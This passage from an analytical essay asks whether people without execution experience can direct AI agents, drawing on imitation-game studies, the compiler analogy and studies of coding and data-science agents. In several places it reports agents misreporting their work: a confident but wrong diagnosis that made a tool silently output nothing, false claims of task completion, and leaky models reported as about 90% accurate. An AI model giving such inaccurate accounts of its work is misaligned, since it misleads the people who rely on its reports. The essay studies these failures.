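Later games with blind people were even more lopsided. Blind pretenders passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted pretenders passed as blind only 13% of the time. One judge asked how accurately a person could see where a tennis ball had landed. A blind pretender answered that players are often badly placed to judge, and that even a line judge couldn't tell a ball on the line from one a millimetre out. He had learned enough about what seeing is like from other people's conversation to answer this question.

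### Blind and sighted people crossing the road

A later experiment was less encouraging. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and describe their thoughts. Each person did this twice, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group, which produced 32 descriptions.

The researchers then showed all 32 descriptions to 221 judges, who had to decide whether each was genuine. Of the judges, 46 were blind, 136 were sighted and had little contact with blind people, and 39 were sighted mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get around. The judges got 4,206 of their 7,072 decisions right, or 59%.

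Someone who calls every description genuine will recognise all the genuine ones but miss every pretender. To allow for such habits, the researchers measured sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of genuine descriptions that a judge calls genuine, F is the share of pretended ones that she calls genuine, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means she is guessing. The percentages in the table show roughly how often a judge with the given d′ would be right if she favoured neither answer.

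| Judges | Spotting sighted people who pretend to be blind | Spotting blind people who pretend to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |

Blind judges were the best at spotting sighted pretenders, as the researchers had predicted. But sighted judges spotted blind pretenders nearly as well, though the researchers had predicted they would be unable to. The large advantage that blind people had in the earlier games almost disappeared.

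The two experiments differ in ways that might explain this. Judges in the original game can choose their own questions and follow up on the answers, whereas Arsal and colleagues asked everyone about crossing a road, which people do with their eyes and bodies. Seven of their eight blind participants had been blind from birth and the other from the age of three, while the blind people in Collins and Evans's games had lost their sight in early childhood. Some of the judges may also have used clues that had little to do with understanding, such as length. Descriptions by blind people averaged 338 words, and those by sighted pretenders averaged 184.

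The mobility specialists are the most relevant group for the question about leaders. They were sighted but had worked with blind people for 13 years on average. Like a manager reading a progress report, they had to judge whether an account of someone else's work was credible. They scored higher than other sighted people, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Years of contact with practitioners may therefore help less than Collins's own success suggests. However, the researchers didn't ask the specialists to pretend to be blind, and they might have done better at that.

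### Managers who come from another field

Some leaders have plenty of practice, but in a different field from the one they manage. In *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'* (2007), Collins and Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, considered how such leaders manage large physics projects without ever having done research in the field. These managers have to make technical decisions that the project's scientists will respect.

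Part of the answer is interactional expertise, and the rest is what Collins and Sanders call referred expertise, which is experience in one field that someone uses to manage work in another. The name comes from referred pain, which is felt in a different part of the body from the injury. Someone who has built a particle detector may know nothing about telescope mirrors, but she has learned that prototypes behave better than finished machines, that the last tenth of a job can take half the time, and that a confident young physicist may be wrong. She can use that knowledge to judge an engineer's claim that the mirror will be ready by June.

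Sanders himself had studied under the particle physicist Sam Ting and gained a lot of experience of project work at Los Alamos before he joined LIGO, according to an interview in CERN Courier. The interview also quotes him as saying that managing large science facilities takes experience and skills that research scientists don't usually have.

Referred expertise weakens the claim that leaders must have done the particular work they direct. It doesn't show that they can manage without any execution experience, because managers like Sanders have a great deal. A retired programmer who directs AI agents in bookkeeping might benefit from referred expertise, but a graduate who has only ever set goals for machines would have none. It's also uncertain how well such experience carries over, since Collins and Sanders relied on managers' accounts of their own work and didn't measure how good their decisions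 were.

### Ribeiro and Lima's objection

Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans, came to doubt that people could gain interactional expertise through talk alone. In *The value of practice* (2016), he and Francisco Lima argued that deep understanding depends on practice. They wrote that there was not a single example of anyone who had gained interactional expertise from language alone. Collins, for instance, had visited the detectors as well as talking about them. They proposed that what people understand depends on whether they have only heard about the work, been physically close to it, or done it. As evidence, they described training programmes in which trainees found it helpful to see the place where they would work.

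They also objected that the imitation game may reveal more about how well the judges ask questions than about what the pretenders understand. Colour-blind judges ask difficult questions because they are familiar with life both with and without colour vision, while most people with normal vision have never had to think about what is special about seeing colour.

Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, reply that Ribeiro and Lima confuse an efficient way of learning with a necessary one. Seeing the work helps, but that doesn't mean nobody can learn without it. A society needs tennis players to have a language of tennis, but once that language exists, an individual who has never played can learn to understand the game from people who have. They accept that judges matter, but point out that a pretender still has to give plausible answers.

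Collins gives an example from a visit to TAMA, a detector in Tokyo. Many physicists thought that stray light reflecting off the inside of a tube was disturbing the results. His host disagreed, because shaking the tube made no difference to the output. At a conference soon afterwards, Collins repeated this to Sanders, who changed his mind. A description was enough to persuade Sanders, who hadn't shaken the tube, and Collins can't remember whether he had shaken it himself. However, Sanders was an experimental physicist and could probably imagine the shaken tube very well, which is what Ribeiro and Lima would expect.

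Collins and Evans consider the experiment with blind people their best evidence, because blind people can't pick up an understanding of sight by watching. Results published five years later by Arsal and colleagues make this evidence look weaker. But Collins had already conceded an exception, suggesting that some disabilities present from birth might affect how the brain develops and so prevent a person from understanding certain practices through talk. Most of the blind people in the 2021 experiment fall under that exception, so its results don't refute him.

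Collins and Evans claim that someone with the fullest interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. The argument is hard to settle because this claim is so strong, and they admit that it may be wrong and is hard to test. A goal-setter needs much less expertise. The client with the builder in her garden only has to understand enough about foundations to make a sensible choice. The evidence from the games and Collins's own career makes it plausible that people can learn this much by talking, even if practice would teach them more.

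### From good answers to good goals

Collins argues that being able to pass as a physicist is close to being able to direct physicists, though there is still a gap between the two. He has sat in on committees that decide which technologies a project will pursue, and their members work by talking, not by doing experiments or calculations. Similarly, scientists who review research proposals have rarely practised the methods they judge. If technical decisions are made by talking, someone fluent in that talk should be able to take part in making them.

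But Collins observed how these committees work, which doesn't show that they choose well. Their members can also rely on results that practitioners have produced and will defend if challenged. And in an imitation game the judge asks all the questions, so a pretender never has to notice that an important one is missing. Noticing such gaps is a large part of spotting a silent failure. The pretender also doesn't have to commit money to an answer that nobody can check for ten years.

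After passing his test, Collins tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself. He ended up in another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans now describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided. One failure doesn't prove much, but it suggests that a person can sound right on questions a field has settled and still go wrong on new ones. Choosing a new goal often means answering a question that nobody has settled.

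Interactional expertise also takes a long time to acquire. Collins spent nearly a decade immersed in the field before he passed the test, travelling to most of its conferences and exchanging many emails with physicists. Reading wouldn't have been enough, because professional journals contain papers that everyone in the field ignores, and an outsider can't tell which they are. Collins and Evans add that a clear explanation can make readers feel that they understand a science when they don't. An executive with a well-designed screen of figures has the same problem, since she can't tell from it which figures her staff don't believe.

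She might try to make up for this by questioning an AI agent about the work. In 2016 Collins still thought computers were far from speaking fluently, but today's language models can discuss almost any trade for as long as she likes. Nobody knows whether such conversations could replace years spent among practitioners. An agent may explain how bookkeepers handle refunds but never mention that one branch's figures are always wrong in December, as a bookkeeper would over lunch.

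Collins and Evans also suspect that interactional expertise fades without regular contact with people who do the work. An executive who learned to talk like a bookkeeper ten years ago may therefore need bookkeepers around her to stay fluent. If her company hands all its bookkeeping to AI agents, she will slowly lose that fluency, and her successor will have no bookkeepers to learn from.

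## Is an AI agent an abstraction layer in the way a compiler is?

An AI agent fits the definition of an abstraction layer, but so do builders and bookkeepers. Anyone who cites the compiler's good record to support the counterargument must show that agents are dependable for the same reasons.

### The case for yes

In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, Anil Dash (2026) argues from the history of assembly language. Older programmers he knew at first checked the assembly code their tools produced, then gradually stopped looking. A few specialists kept writing it by hand, for example to get extreme performance out of games consoles, but very few newcomers learned it. Dash thinks Python and other programming languages may go the same way. Teams would write specifications, mostly as ordinary text documents, and agents would turn them into code that nobody on the team reads.

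He attaches conditions to this. The team has to define how the software should work, give the agents enough context, and pay for enough spare attempts to cope with failures. It also has to test the result, and some of the testers must be people, including "a named, accountable party".

*Agentic Coding* (Rizvi-Martel, 2026) adds that programmers distrusted earlier layers much as they now distrust agents. Programmers did distrust FORTRAN, but they also distrusted the "automatic programming" systems before it, which deserved it. Early distrust is therefore weak evidence of how good a new layer will turn out to be.

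### The case for no

*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an article from the security company Trail of Bits, rejects the analogy. Its writer kept hearing at an AI engineering conference that developers would soon stop looking at code, just as C programmers stopped looking at assembly. He replies that programmers gave up control when they moved from assembly to C and later to Python, but not determinism, since the same source code kept the same meaning. A language model, by contrast, may write different code each time it gets the same request. If a programmer asks it to "add error handling", it might catch errors, check the inputs, return error codes or keep a log.

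The software engineer Martin Fowler partly agrees with both sides. In *LLMs bring new nature of abstraction* (2025), he predicts a change as large as the move from assembly to the first high-level languages. But he recalls that when he compiled a Fortran function a hundred times, he got exactly the same bugs every time, whereas he can't store a prompt and expect the same behaviour from it tomorrow. A colleague of his describes this as moving up a level of abstraction while also "moving sideways into non-determinism".

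Models have a setting called temperature that controls how much their answers vary. Loukides explains that turning it down to zero helps only while the prompt and the model both stay the same, but programmers change the prompt whenever they want better code, and companies keep updating the model.

For some purposes this variation matters little, because a team can store the code and throw away the prompt. If an agent writes an accountant a working script to match payments, she can run it every month, and it will be as repeatable as any other program. The variation comes back if she asks for a new version or has the agent match the payments itself each month.

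In that case she needs to know how the agent is unreliable. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives an example in a conference keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). An agent that scores 70% might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or have a 30% chance of failing at any task. The accountant could learn which jobs to give the first agent, but the second could fail at any of them. Narayanan's team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability, which includes consistency, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

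### A model can be repeatable and wrong

Determinism makes mistakes easier to find, but it doesn't prevent them. Fowler's Fortran function had the same bugs on every compilation. A compiler can also be correct without being deterministic. Leroy's rule lets the compiled program do anything the source code allows, so a compiler that chose at random between correct translations would still satisfy it.

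The most interesting example in the Trail of Bits article is a C function that adds 1 to an integer. The writer asked three leading models of the time to translate it into Python. All three gave the same answer, so randomness was not the problem, but he argues that they all changed the function's meaning. Python's integers can grow without limit, whereas overflowing a signed integer in C is undefined behaviour.

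The translation is correct by Leroy's rule, because a program that goes over the limit isn't safe, and the two functions return the same number for every input that stays within it. The translation is wrong only if the C programmer relied on what her own compiler did when a number went over the limit, such as wrapping round to a negative number, and the code doesn't show whether she did. Trail of Bits also makes this point, which is a better objection than the one about determinism because a perfectly repeatable model would have the same problem.

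A C program and the C standard together determine which translations are correct, but no standard does this for an English request. Many programs would be reasonable responses to the request, and the user would be happy with only some of them. Even a deterministic agent, which returns the same program every time, may return one the user would reject.

Variation can even be useful. If a user runs her request five times and gets programs that behave differently, she learns that she left something unspecified. Yang and colleagues similarly found compiler bugs by comparing outputs. But agreement doesn't show that a request was clear, since the three models agreed about the C function.

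### Three ways to remove duplicate customers

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to "remove duplicate customers" from this list:

| Record | Name | Email | Address | Owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann Lee | Family account | 4 Mill Road | £0 |
| 2 | Ann Lee | Family account | 4 Mill Road | £0 |
| 3 | Tom Lee | Family account | 4 Mill Road | £120 |
| 4 | Ann Lee | Work account | 4 Mill Road | £80 |

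The agent has to choose a rule for what counts as a duplicate. Suppose that it keeps the earliest record in each group of duplicates and deletes the others. Three rules would be reasonable:

- **Everything matches.** The agent deletes record 2. Three records remain, with £200 owed. If Ann has simply started using her work email, she is still on the list twice.
- **The email matches.** The agent deletes records 2 and 3. Two records remain, with £80 owed. Tom has disappeared along with his debt, and both remaining records have Ann's name on them.
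- **The name and address match.** The agent deletes records 2 and 4. Ann and Tom remain, with £120 owed. This list looks the best, but Ann's £80 debt has gone. If record 4 belongs to a daughter with the same name as her mother, a customer has gone too.

All three programs would run without an error, and each would leave a list with no duplicates by its own rule. Which one is right depends on whether there is a daughter, which nobody can tell from the list, and on what the owner wants the list for. To post one catalogue to each household, she needs only one of the four records, but to send bills, she has to keep every debt.

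A programmer writing the code by hand would have had to specify which columns to compare, so she would at least have noticed there was a choice. The shop owner may never find out, because few customers will complain that a debt has vanished.

She could avoid all this without knowing how to program by asking the agent to merge records only if they belong to the same person, to keep the total owed at £200, and to give her a list of doubtful cases. That takes domain expertise and some idea of what might go wrong, which she may well have from once tidying up a customer list herself.

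Fowler (2026) notes in *Recent Changes* that any fairly large organisation has specialised vocabulary foreign to a language model. Even "customer" might mean a person at one company and an account shared by a whole family at another.

In an interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, Fowler suggested thinking about unreliable tools in terms of tolerances, as other engineers already do, including his wife, who designs structures. This works well for steel beams, whose strength varies within a range that engineers can measure and allow for. It would also help with an agent that occasionally misspells a name. It helps much less when the agent has misunderstood the request, because the agent may then do the opposite of what was asked, such as deleting Tom instead of keeping him.

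### Dijkstra's objection to English

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra foresaw this kind of trouble in the late 1970s, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He argued that an interface affects the total amount of work as well as how it is divided, because the two sides have to communicate across it. A badly chosen interface can therefore give both sides more to do. He was responding to the hope that machines that accepted ordinary language would do more of the work and make life easier for people.

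Dijkstra thought formal notation was a privilege because a few simple rules for using it exclude all sorts of nonsense. He believed Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, while good symbols later let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius. Whitehead praised notation for much the same reason. Dijkstra wrote that our native languages feel natural because they are so easy to use for "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". The instruction "Remove duplicate customers" isn't nonsense, but its incompleteness is similarly easy to miss.

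Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in English would be as hard to build as to use. He guessed that if people had started with only natural language, they might have needed a few thousand years to develop a usable formal system. He underestimated how well a machine could guess what people mean. An agent can use what it has learned from other customer lists to infer that two Ann Lees at one address are probably the same person, and it can question an instruction that looks like a mistake.

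But he seems to have been right that the work shifts to making the request precise. As the shop owner adds rules to her request, it starts to look like a program. Loukides expects people to develop stylised, less ambiguous dialects of English for writing such requests, and Dash's specifications and tests are a step in that direction.

*Let's talk about LLMs* (2026), an essay by a professional programmer, finds the same idea in Fred Brooks's *No Silver Bullet*. Brooks thought the hard part of building software was specifying, designing and testing the ideas behind it, and that coding them was comparatively easy. He also quoted David Parnas, who called automatic programming a "euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers currently had. If Parnas was right, people who write detailed specifications for agents are programmers, and they will need practice at writing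 specifications and seeing them fail, just as C programmers need practice at C. Dash's analogy fits people who have had that practice much better than people who have only stated goals.

### Agents as contractors

A compiler either translates a program or reports an error. An agent can ask whether Tom and Ann share an email account, explain why it deleted record 4, and restore it if the shop owner objects. In these ways it is more like the builder who phones about soft clay. Trail of Bits also prefers the comparison to a human worker, and recommends treating a model's code like the work of a junior developer seeing the project for the first time.

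The article gives an example of what can go wrong. A developer who suspected that someone had copied his code ran Vendetect, a program that looks for code copied between two software projects, and it crashed. He asked the AI model Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function, wrote a detailed explanation and submitted a rewritten version of the function. Even the reviewer, who had written Vendetect, found the explanation plausible. Vendetect no longer crashed with the new version.

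But Vendetect now produced no output, and its tests failed. The original function had been fine. The developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in a capital letter, and his Mac treated them as the same file. Someone checking whether his code had been stolen could easily have taken an empty report to mean that it hadn't.

The ability to explain and repair is useful, but a confident explanation can hide a mistake. The reviewer found this one convincing despite his experience. He caught the problem by looking at the output and running the tests, but someone who knew the program had to find the real cause.

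Clients of human contractors also rely on more than explanations. They have the builder's reputation and the courts, and in some trades a professional body can stop a bad practitioner from working. Loukides compares someone who has a chatbot write a program to an airline passenger, who chooses the destination but leaves the flying to the pilot. Passengers can reasonably do this because pilots need a licence and share the risk of a crash.

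Agents have some of these supports in another form. Popular models have reputations, built on far more jobs than any builder could complete. But a company can replace a model with a new version that behaves differently, so a model's reputation may be a weaker guide to next month's work than a builder's 20 good years. Second opinions are also less useful if several models make the same assumption, as they did with the C function.

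An agent has no money or licence to lose, so someone else has to be liable for what it does. Depending on the law and the contract, that could be the company that sells the agent or the customer who uses it. Dash's accountable party is one way to settle in advance who is responsible for the result. No professional body can strike off an agent, but independent evaluators serve part of the same purpose by testing models and publishing the results. AI as Normal Technology describes evaluation as an increasingly specialised field that resists automation. An evaluator can warn people about a model that often deletes the wrong records, but can't tell the shop owner whether it has deleted any of her records.

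### Narayanan and Kapoor against Wentworth

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are optimistic about what people will do once agents carry out the work. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they expected jobs to change rather than vanish. In slides of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will be "about specification & AI control", and he compares this change to the industrial revolution, which also redefined nearly all work.

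Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated this view in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), which divides much knowledge work into deciding, executing and delivering. AI shrinks the executing part, but they think deciding and delivering resist automation in a way that more capable models alone won't overcome. In his keynote, Narayanan puts coding and debugging at perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If agents did that third instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer could do 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as much work. Under Brooks's old rule of thumb, which gives coding only a sixth of a project's time, the figure would be 1.2 times.

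Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who leaves the heavy lifting to the machine but controls it. He thinks that staying in control when delivering software requires understanding the code well enough to answer for it, so the comparison doesn't support the counterargument. He also warns against a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had. He advises mastering a task before using AI for it.

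Other optimists are describing experienced engineers like themselves. Willison (2025) quotes the developer Obie Fernandez, who says agents take care of the mechanical part of coding and leave him with judgement, trade-offs and intent. Fernandez adds that this is what "someone at my experience level" has to offer anyway. These accounts make it plausible that an experienced engineer can move up to setting goals, but they don't show whether a beginner can start there.

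John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), is much more pessimistic. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023), he argues that the main obstacle to handing over intellectual work is the client's ignorance. A client who doesn't understand a field may ask for something impossible, misunderstand the answer, or accept work that only looks right. Making the expert more capable or honest does little to fix this.

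Wentworth's most worrying point is that a client who can't tell when something has gone wrong can't fix it, so she can repeat a process for years without getting better at it. He thinks better interfaces help somewhat, but their designers have to know which mistakes users are likely to make. He would rather have clients learn more about the field themselves, and he expects even partial understanding to make mistakes less likely.

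Both sides therefore want the person in charge to understand the work. They disagree mainly about whether she is likely to.

### When checking is easier than doing

The usual reply to Wentworth is that checking work is often easier than doing it. Most people who can't fix a dripping tap can tell when it has stopped dripping. If people could only recognise good work they could have done themselves, a brilliant human scientist would have as much trouble convincing them as a machine would.

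How far this reply goes depends on the task, and often on which part of the task the client needs to check:

| Task | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem with a proof assistant | Whether every step follows | Whether the theorem captures what people need |
| Removing duplicate customers | Whether the total owed is still £200 | Whether two Ann Lees are the same person |
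| Building a website | Whether customers can place an order | Whether an attacker can break in |
| Planning a company's next ten years | Whether the budget adds up | Whether the plan is a good one |

The easier checks compare a result with something definite and give an answer quickly. The harder ones depend on facts or purposes that nobody wrote down, on everything an attacker might try, or on events years away.

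*Let's talk about LLMs* gives an example of a team checking the wrong things. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular set of tools for making websites. Agents reviewed the new code and other agents responded to the reviews, but the first public release couldn't run the most basic Next.js application, and outsiders reported security problems. The rebuilding process had copied tests from Next.js one feature at a time, which covered normal use well but missed some of the tests that the original developers had added over the years for unusual cases, including one that checked whether a component failed safely. Anyone can see that a basic application won't run, but noticing that a security test is missing requires knowing that it should be there.

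The same division exists within alignment research. The speaker in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* is most optimistic about handing AI the research that people can evaluate with experiments and formal methods. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, but the speaker hopes that progress on the easier kind will help with it. A related essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, points out that many other fields have trouble evaluating automated work, so companies will work hard to solve the problem. It also warns that bad work may do less harm in those fields, and that the solutions might arrive too late for alignment.

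How easily a result can be checked also affects how good agents are at producing it. AI as Normal Technology observes that AI is still much better at tasks with verifiable results than at other tasks. A shop owner can therefore expect her agent to help most with work she could have checked anyway. It is likely to be least dependable on questions such as whether to open a second shop, where she would also find it hardest to tell a good answer from a bad one.

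## How well do people direct AI agents in work they cannot do?

Comparisons with compilers and builders can only suggest how well people will direct AI agents, but by 2026 researchers could also study people doing it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users from other professions got code that seemed to work almost as often as software professionals did. This is probably the strongest evidence for the counterargument so far, but it depends heavily on how Anthropic identified experts and defined success.

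### How Anthropic rated the sessions

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model, read each transcript and answered a fixed set of questions about it. The researchers saw only totals for groups of users.

The model inferred each user's occupation from clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary. It was instructed not to treat coding as a sign that someone codes for a living, so a lawyer's session building a script to find contracts with missing clauses would count as legal work. It assigned an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

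It also listed the important decisions in each session and judged who made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical user is therefore close to a goal-setter, although the agent makes some of the planning decisions too.

The model then rated each user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert, based on how precisely she gave directions, what she asked Claude to verify, and whether she corrected Claude more often than it corrected her. A senior engineer asking her first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she specified exactly which rules a script must enforce and caught the month-end case it got wrong.

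Finally, the model judged whether the user had achieved what she set out to do. To count as a "verified success", a session also needed hard evidence, such as passing tests, changes saved to the project's history, or the user confirming she had what she wanted. A session can succeed without leaving such evidence, so a verified success rate of 30% doesn't mean the other 70% failed.

### Expertise mattered more than occupation

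| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Produced code, software occupations | 34% | 89% |
| Produced code, other occupations | 29% | 88% |
| All, novices | 15% | 77% |
| All, intermediate to expert | 28–33% | 91–92% |
| Hit trouble, novices | 4% | 60% |
| Hit trouble, experts | 15% | 80–81% |

In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups had a success rate within seven percentage points of the software group's. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that skill at managing people might carry over to agents, but also that managers may be more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

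The gap between novices and everyone else was much larger. The researchers adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working grasp of the problem seems to bring most of the benefit. Experts also got more from each instruction, with a typical prompt leading the agent to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

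Novices had particular difficulty when something went wrong, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same step. They gave up on 19% of these sessions without getting any code, while everyone else gave up on 5–7%. Experts' troubled sessions involved tasks worth about twice as much as novices' did. But harder problems should have lowered the experts' success rate, so this difference probably doesn't explain why they did better.

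Anthropic concludes that success depends on how well people understand the problem they are trying to solve, not on whether they trained as programmers. If so, domain expertise can largely replace execution experience, at least in programming.

### Who counted as an expert?

The comparison between occupations doesn't show how well people who can't program did, because the non-software users include people who can, such as a physicist who has written simulations for ten years or a financial analyst who uses Python every day. People like these are probably more likely than their colleagues to try a coding agent. Coding skill may therefore matter more than the five-point gap between occupations suggests. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) links computer science achievement to skill at vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary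 language and leaving the code to an AI. The study mostly used applications with buttons and screens, which people can check by trying them out. If a computing background helps there, it may well help more where faults are harder to see.

The expertise rating isn't a clean measure of domain expertise either, because it also reflects knowledge of programming. The engineer with the Rust question understands her problem but is rated a beginner because she doesn't know the language. The expert in Anthropic's table of examples shows deep knowledge of the code and its technical setting. Some users must have earned high ratings for knowing how to program and others for knowing the problem, and the success rates combine the two groups. The accountant who has never used Python illustrates what the scale allows, but it would be useful to know how many real users were like her.

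Part of the link between expertise and success also comes from how the two were rated. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert and is also more likely to end up with passing tests, which count as evidence of success. A user who corrects Claude also looks more expert, and those corrections may have rescued the session. The same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly might have made its user look more expert.

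Anthropic was studying its own product, and the company benefits if people believe that anyone can use it. The researchers did check the model's ratings against other evidence. For example, automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model classified as writing or changing code. This supports the model's classification of the work people did, but there is no automatic record of who understood that work.

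### Counting mistakes that nobody noticed

Anthropic's researchers couldn't see what happened after a session ended, so a failure that nobody noticed during the session would usually have counted as a success. This could distort the comparison between novices and experts, because experts notice more mistakes.

Suppose a novice and an expert each run 100 sessions. For each person, the agent does 70 tasks correctly and gets the other 30 wrong in a way that passes its tests. The novice notices none of the mistakes, while the expert notices 20, gets the agent to fix 12 and gives up on the other eight.

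The expert had 82 real successes and the novice had 70, but the novice looks better in the transcripts, which show 100 successes for the novice and 92 for the expert.

In Anthropic's data the experts did better despite this problem, so their real advantage could be larger than the figures show. But the way the model rated expertise tends to exaggerate that advantage, and nobody can tell from the transcripts which distortion is bigger.

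Silent failures are common enough to matter in at least some kinds of work. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents on design tasks in the software that engineers use to draw parts. Agents working without enforced checks claimed to have finished 153 of 156 attempts, but only 64% of those claims were true. In 22 attempts, the agent produced a solid shape that displayed properly but failed at least one check of whether it met the requirements. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) documents software repairs that passed their tests but left a security hole. The paper describes its collection as a conservative estimate because its methods could have missed other cases.

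In *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real sessions with coding agents, only about 60% of the code the agents wrote survived into the versions that users saved in their projects. Users may have discarded the rest because it was wrong or because they changed their minds. Saved code can also be wrong, particularly if the person who saved it couldn't read it. To find out how well novices do, researchers would have to test the programs months later.

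### A data-science task with a hidden mistake

A small experiment can examine whether people understand the work they accept, which 400,000 transcripts can't show. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud as they worked with an AI agent. Five were data scientists, and the other 15 were split evenly among designers, product managers and software engineers.

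Participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data described employees' working habits but didn't record who had left, and the instructions stated this. Each participant therefore needed another measure to stand in for leaving.

Suppose an agent labels everyone who spends less than five hours a week in meetings as "likely to leave", then trains a model to predict that label from data that include hours spent in meetings. The model will look extremely accurate because it only has to rediscover the five-hour rule, but it will have learned nothing about who leaves. Data scientists call this label leakage. When Ma and colleagues tested the task with a single prompt, the agent made this kind of mistake by default and reported an accuracy of around 90% or more.

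The participants had 30 minutes. The company had previously used the same task to assess applicants for data-science jobs, who had several days to complete it without AI.

Ma and colleagues divided the participants into eight experts and 12 novices based on their self-reported experience and confidence in data science. Four of the five software engineers were novices. The researchers scored each person's work separately for completeness (whether all the required parts were there) and validity (whether the reasoning was sound), and used questions to test how well participants understood the data and the model.

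The novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete than the experts'. Half of the novices produced a full set of working code and example results, compared with only two of the eight experts. The experts' work was slightly more valid, at 59% compared with 50%. The biggest difference was in understanding, where experts scored 51% and novices 22%.

Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 submitted one with label leakage without noticing. Two experts, both data scientists, recognised the leakage, but none of the novices did, including the software engineers. Being able to program evidently didn't help the engineers see that the model was circular, which fits Anthropic's claim that understanding the problem matters more than knowing how to code.

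### Delegating, trusting and checking

Expertise didn't help people who didn't use it, and three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One of them gave the whole task to three subagents, chose not to look at what they were doing, and ran out of time before he could review the result. By contrast, a data scientist who worked through the problem himself understood everything but finished only an eighth of the task.

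A designer with no background in data science sent two prompts, the first with the full instructions and the second asking whether the prototype met all the requirements. His work was 100% complete, but his understanding was 0%. Another designer spent the session asking sensible questions. By the end he had produced nothing and still couldn't explain much of what he had asked about.

Participants who made more of the decisions themselves finished less (a correlation of −0.59) but understood more (0.73). *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) similarly found that coding agents made computer science students more productive at building websites but harmed their understanding.

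Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results at the end (correlation 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. Novices also tended to overestimate how closely they supervised the agent. Seven of the 12 claimed a more active role than the researchers observed, and none claimed a less active one. A company that asks its staff whether they review their agents' work may therefore get misleading answers from novices, who are the greatest concern.

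Some novices had agents check the work, including the designer with the two prompts and a software engineer who had several agents criticise each other. Both ended up with complete work, but neither found the leakage. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports much the same weakness in the agents it tested. They tried to verify nearly every solution, and when they reported an error they were right about 93% of the time. But they missed many wrong solutions and repaired only about half of the errors they correctly identified. An agent's warning is therefore worth taking seriously, but a report of no errors is much weaker evidence that the work is correct.

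People had trouble even without AI when Ma and colleagues asked them, in a separate exercise, to find the flaws in an analysis. About 70% spotted one flaw that was obvious from the text, but nobody caught one that required comparing the text with the numbers. The written conclusions discussed what a negative correlation would mean, though the correlations in the results were practically zero.

The study was small, and Ma and colleagues present its findings as hypotheses for others to test. The difference in validity between experts and novices could easily be due to chance. The time limit may have created much of the trade-off between finishing and understanding. With three days, a careful data scientist might have done both, but a novice would have needed to learn some data science first. Because the experts rated their own expertise partly by how long and how often they had done such work,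 the study can't separate knowing about data science from having practised it.

### Marketers who had never written the article

An experiment at IG, a British financial trading company, comes closer to separating the two. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups of employees on writing articles for the company's website. Twelve were web analysts, who wrote such articles regularly. Twenty-six were marketing specialists, who had related jobs but didn't usually write them. Forty were technology specialists, mostly software developers and data scientists, whose jobs had nothing to do with marketing.

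Everyone planned an article and then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some people IG's own generative AI tools and left the others to work without them. IG then graded the results out of five. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average scores:

| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
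| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

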